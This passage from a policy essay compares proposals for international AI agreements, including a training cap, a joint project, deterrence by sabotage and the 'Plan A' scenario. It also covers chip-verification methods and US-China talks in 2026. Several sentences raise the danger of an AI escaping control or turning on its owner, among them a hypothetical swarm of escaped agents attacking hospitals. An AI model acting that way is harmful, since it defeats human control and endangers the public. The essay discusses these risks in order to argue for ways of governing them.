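Rendall and colleagues also suggest a way for states to cooperate without a treaty. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each can benefit from giving safety methods away. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike these locks, which don't make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI more obedient can also make it more useful to an army.

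### Four proposals

| Proposal | What it limits | How states check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on training** | The computing power used to train a model, and some research | They track chips and inspect data centres | Other members penalise the offender or disable its data centres |
| **Joint project** | Advanced AI research outside the project | Each country's researchers work inside it, and inspectors look for secret projects | The partners race again, each with what the project has learned |
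| **Threat of sabotage** | Any bid for a decisive lead | They spy on each other | Rivals damage the project, with cyberattacks or, if those fail, bombs |
| **Plan A** | Rapid progress by AI that improves AI | Developers publish their research, and devices monitor data centres | Each side can destroy the other's newer data centres |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would cap training. Its drafters admit that the treaty would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk revealing secrets to inspectors, but they think racing would be worse. Supporters of a cap disagree about how severely to punish a breach. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of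 restarting the race may be enough to deter breaches.

A joint project would remove the reason to hurry, since its members would have no rivals to beat. They could also see the research directly instead of relying on a rival's reports. But every member would learn how to build the most advanced AI and could leave with that knowledge. The project's managers would also hold the concentrated power that Katzke and Futerman fear. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

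In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats instead of a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, so no state should expect to succeed. The proposal thus relies on the same danger of attack to keep the peace that Katzke and Futerman give as a reason not to race.

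Deterrence by sabotage requires no signed agreement, and states can already do some of it. However, it works only if a rival can detect the project in time, is able to stop it, and convinces the other side beforehand that it is willing to do so. Rendall and colleagues report that specialists disagree about whether cyberattacks would work. If a country is a year behind, sabotage that sets the leading project back six months is not enough unless the country can repeat it. The threat of sabotage also encourages developers to hide or spread out their data centres, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

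Plan A, the most detailed of the four, comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 that describes what the group thinks governments should do. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, explains the plan in a podcast episode, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would ban what he calls intelligence explosions, in which AI systems do the research that quickly produces better ones. Each government would regulate its own companies. Developers would publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private, and other companies and countries would be free to catch up. Superintelligence would arrive in about 2040 instead of within a few years.

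The hardest problem for Plan A is that a broken agreement could leave the world worse off than no agreement. If the world's computing power doubled every year and the deal collapsed after five years, the race would restart with 32 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo would therefore make new data centres easy to destroy. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland.

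One critic, in a post also titled *AI 2040*, calls the plan only half a deal because it describes in detail how each side would watch the other and destroy its computers, but not how the two would make decisions. Suppose a Chinese company wanted to train a model that American officials thought dangerous and Chinese officials thought safe. Destroying each other's data centres would be an absurdly large response, and since nobody would carry out that threat over a small breach, it would not prevent small breaches. The AI Futures Project itself gives something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did.

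### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because the most capable AI needs so much of it. Chips are also physical objects that come from a few factories, while anyone can copy software in seconds. A system of checks could work in four steps:

1. Each state declares its AI chips and where they are, and inspectors compare the list with the manufacturers' sales records.
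2. Inspectors confirm that the chips are there.
3. They check what the chips are doing, since the same chips can train a model or run one for customers.
4. Satellites, spies and whistleblowers look for data centres that nobody has declared.

For the second step, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares visits with chips that report their own location. Visits could begin immediately, but governments would have to let foreigners in. A chip could instead answer a coded message from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. This can show that a chip is not on another continent, but the method won't work if someone can copy the chip's secret code.

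Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing or doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips.

The third step is harder. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas running one for customers usually requires much less data exchange, so monitors on the cables could help distinguish the two. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work to see if they get the same result. Kokotajlo estimates that the equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. But much of this technology is unproven. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not exist yet.

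Checks also have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Katzke and Futerman attribute the rarity of arms control largely to this conflict. They are hopeful about arms control for superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, when companies sell their strongest public models to millions of customers and use AI to develop the next ones. Inspectors would have to enter data centres full of business secrets. AI in weapons would be even harder to check, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as drones. A treaty is therefore more likely to succeed if it covers only the largest data centres.

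Some people object that tracking chips would create a surveillance state. Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He has a point, because governments can keep a register of specialised chips in data centres without watching anybody's laptop. The objection becomes stronger if better algorithms let people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, because the register would then have to include those computers too.

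### What a missile treaty can teach

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles. They chose to limit launchers partly because they could count them by satellite, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The freeze largely held, although neither side trusted the other. But the agreement did not limit warheads, and neither side could tell by satellite how many each missile carried. Both countries fitted several to each missile, and by the end of the decade each had thousands more warheads than before. A cap on computing power could likewise lead states to put more effort into algorithms, which can't be monitored by satellite.

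AI differs from nuclear missiles in three ways that matter for a treaty. A missile silo has only one use, so the Americans could tell what it was for without looking inside. A few extra missiles would also have made little difference to countries that already had more than a thousand each, whereas one hidden training run could matter enormously if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. Both differences make AI harder to control by treaty. The third favours a treaty because, as Kokotajlo points out, a country's AI might turn on it, while its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to. Each side therefore has a selfish reason for restraint that was mostly missing in 1972.

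### Hidden projects and sudden breakout

Sceptics argue that the side that cheats would win. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog thinks that China would gain by signing Plan A and running a secret project, even if the project failed, because the treaty would at least slow America down. Plan A would even help the cheating side, since American developers would be publishing their methods. If both sides stopped just short of superintelligence, either could build it quickly, perhaps before the other had decided how to respond.

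Kokotajlo replies that about 99% of the computing power that matters is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project with smuggled chips could not keep up. Work that would take all the declared chips a week would take the remaining 1% almost two years. If spies and whistleblowers had a 5% chance each month of finding the project, they would have about a 71% chance of finding it within two years.

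Better algorithms would weaken this reply. If a discovery made training four times as efficient, the secret project would need only six months, and the chance of detecting the project in time would fall to 26%. Commenters on the announcement of *AI 2040* worry about this. One wants to restrict the publication of AI research, which is the opposite of what Plan A requires. Another doubts that secrecy would help, because the two governments would still know the methods and could each use them without telling the other. Plan A includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, though ideas are much harder to count than chips.

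A treaty also has to address the possibility that a state could benefit from cheating even if it loses the race. Kokotajlo believes that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing America would also slow a secret Chinese project. A cheating state would have to build superintelligence with few experts and little outside review. It would also face the same risk of losing control of it, though that risk can deter only a government that believes in it.

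Friedman objects that monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule but can't give either state a reason to keep accepting the rule after its leaders, its technology or the balance of power have changed. He also rejects the claim that Plan A would be "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He is right about this, but the same is true of every arms treaty, and some of those lasted for decades. A treaty that failed after five years could still be worth having if researchers used the time well and the new data centres did not outlast it.

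### Where the United States and China stand

The two countries are far from any of these agreements, but they are talking. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. In late 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*.

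During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue. Trump uses that term for AI in general, so it does not show that the governments are discussing superintelligence in Katzke and Futerman's sense.

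In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either side to slow down. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

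The channel could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, Chinese leaders might mistake the attack for an act of war, and a quick warning could stop them from retaliating. But to send that warning, the American government would have to tell its main rival about an embarrassing failure. It would be more likely to do so if the two governments had already agreed which incidents to report.

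Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety and keep AI under human control. Xi's statements are weak evidence that he is more worried than Trump, because the country that is behind has more to gain from restraint. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence.

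In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest but vital. Each country would work on safety at home and share some of what it learns, so neither would have to trust the other very much. That makes the proposal a realistic place to start, though it does not address the speed of the race.

### Seeking an agreement while holding a rival back

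While the United States and China talk, each restricts what the other can buy. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened the limits, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new American curbs on AI chips in November. Since 2025, China has restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronics and weapons. It did so in response to American tariffs, not chip controls, but the restrictions give it similar leverage. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

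Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead and also to negotiate with China, and the two aims can support each other. A country that expects to stay behind has a good reason to accept a deal that slows the leader, and the leader can offer to relax its chip controls in return. But if Chinese leaders think the controls are meant to keep their country permanently weaker, they have a strong reason to build their own chip factories, whose output American officials could not easily track. Smuggled chips are also hard to track because nobody declares them. Kokotajlo's list of useful first steps includes either enforcing the export controls or repealing them. Either policy would reduce smuggling.

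The United States would eventually have to choose between letting other countries catch up, as Plan A would, and holding a lead of 12 to 24 months, as Anthropic hopes it will. It could offer to lift its controls in stages as China admitted inspectors, but only if it was willing to let its lead shrink. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead.

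Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, as he believes, the United States would lose little of its lead and would learn whether China is willing to reciprocate. Otherwise, it would lose some of its lead, but it could resume its former speed once it saw that China was not slowing down.
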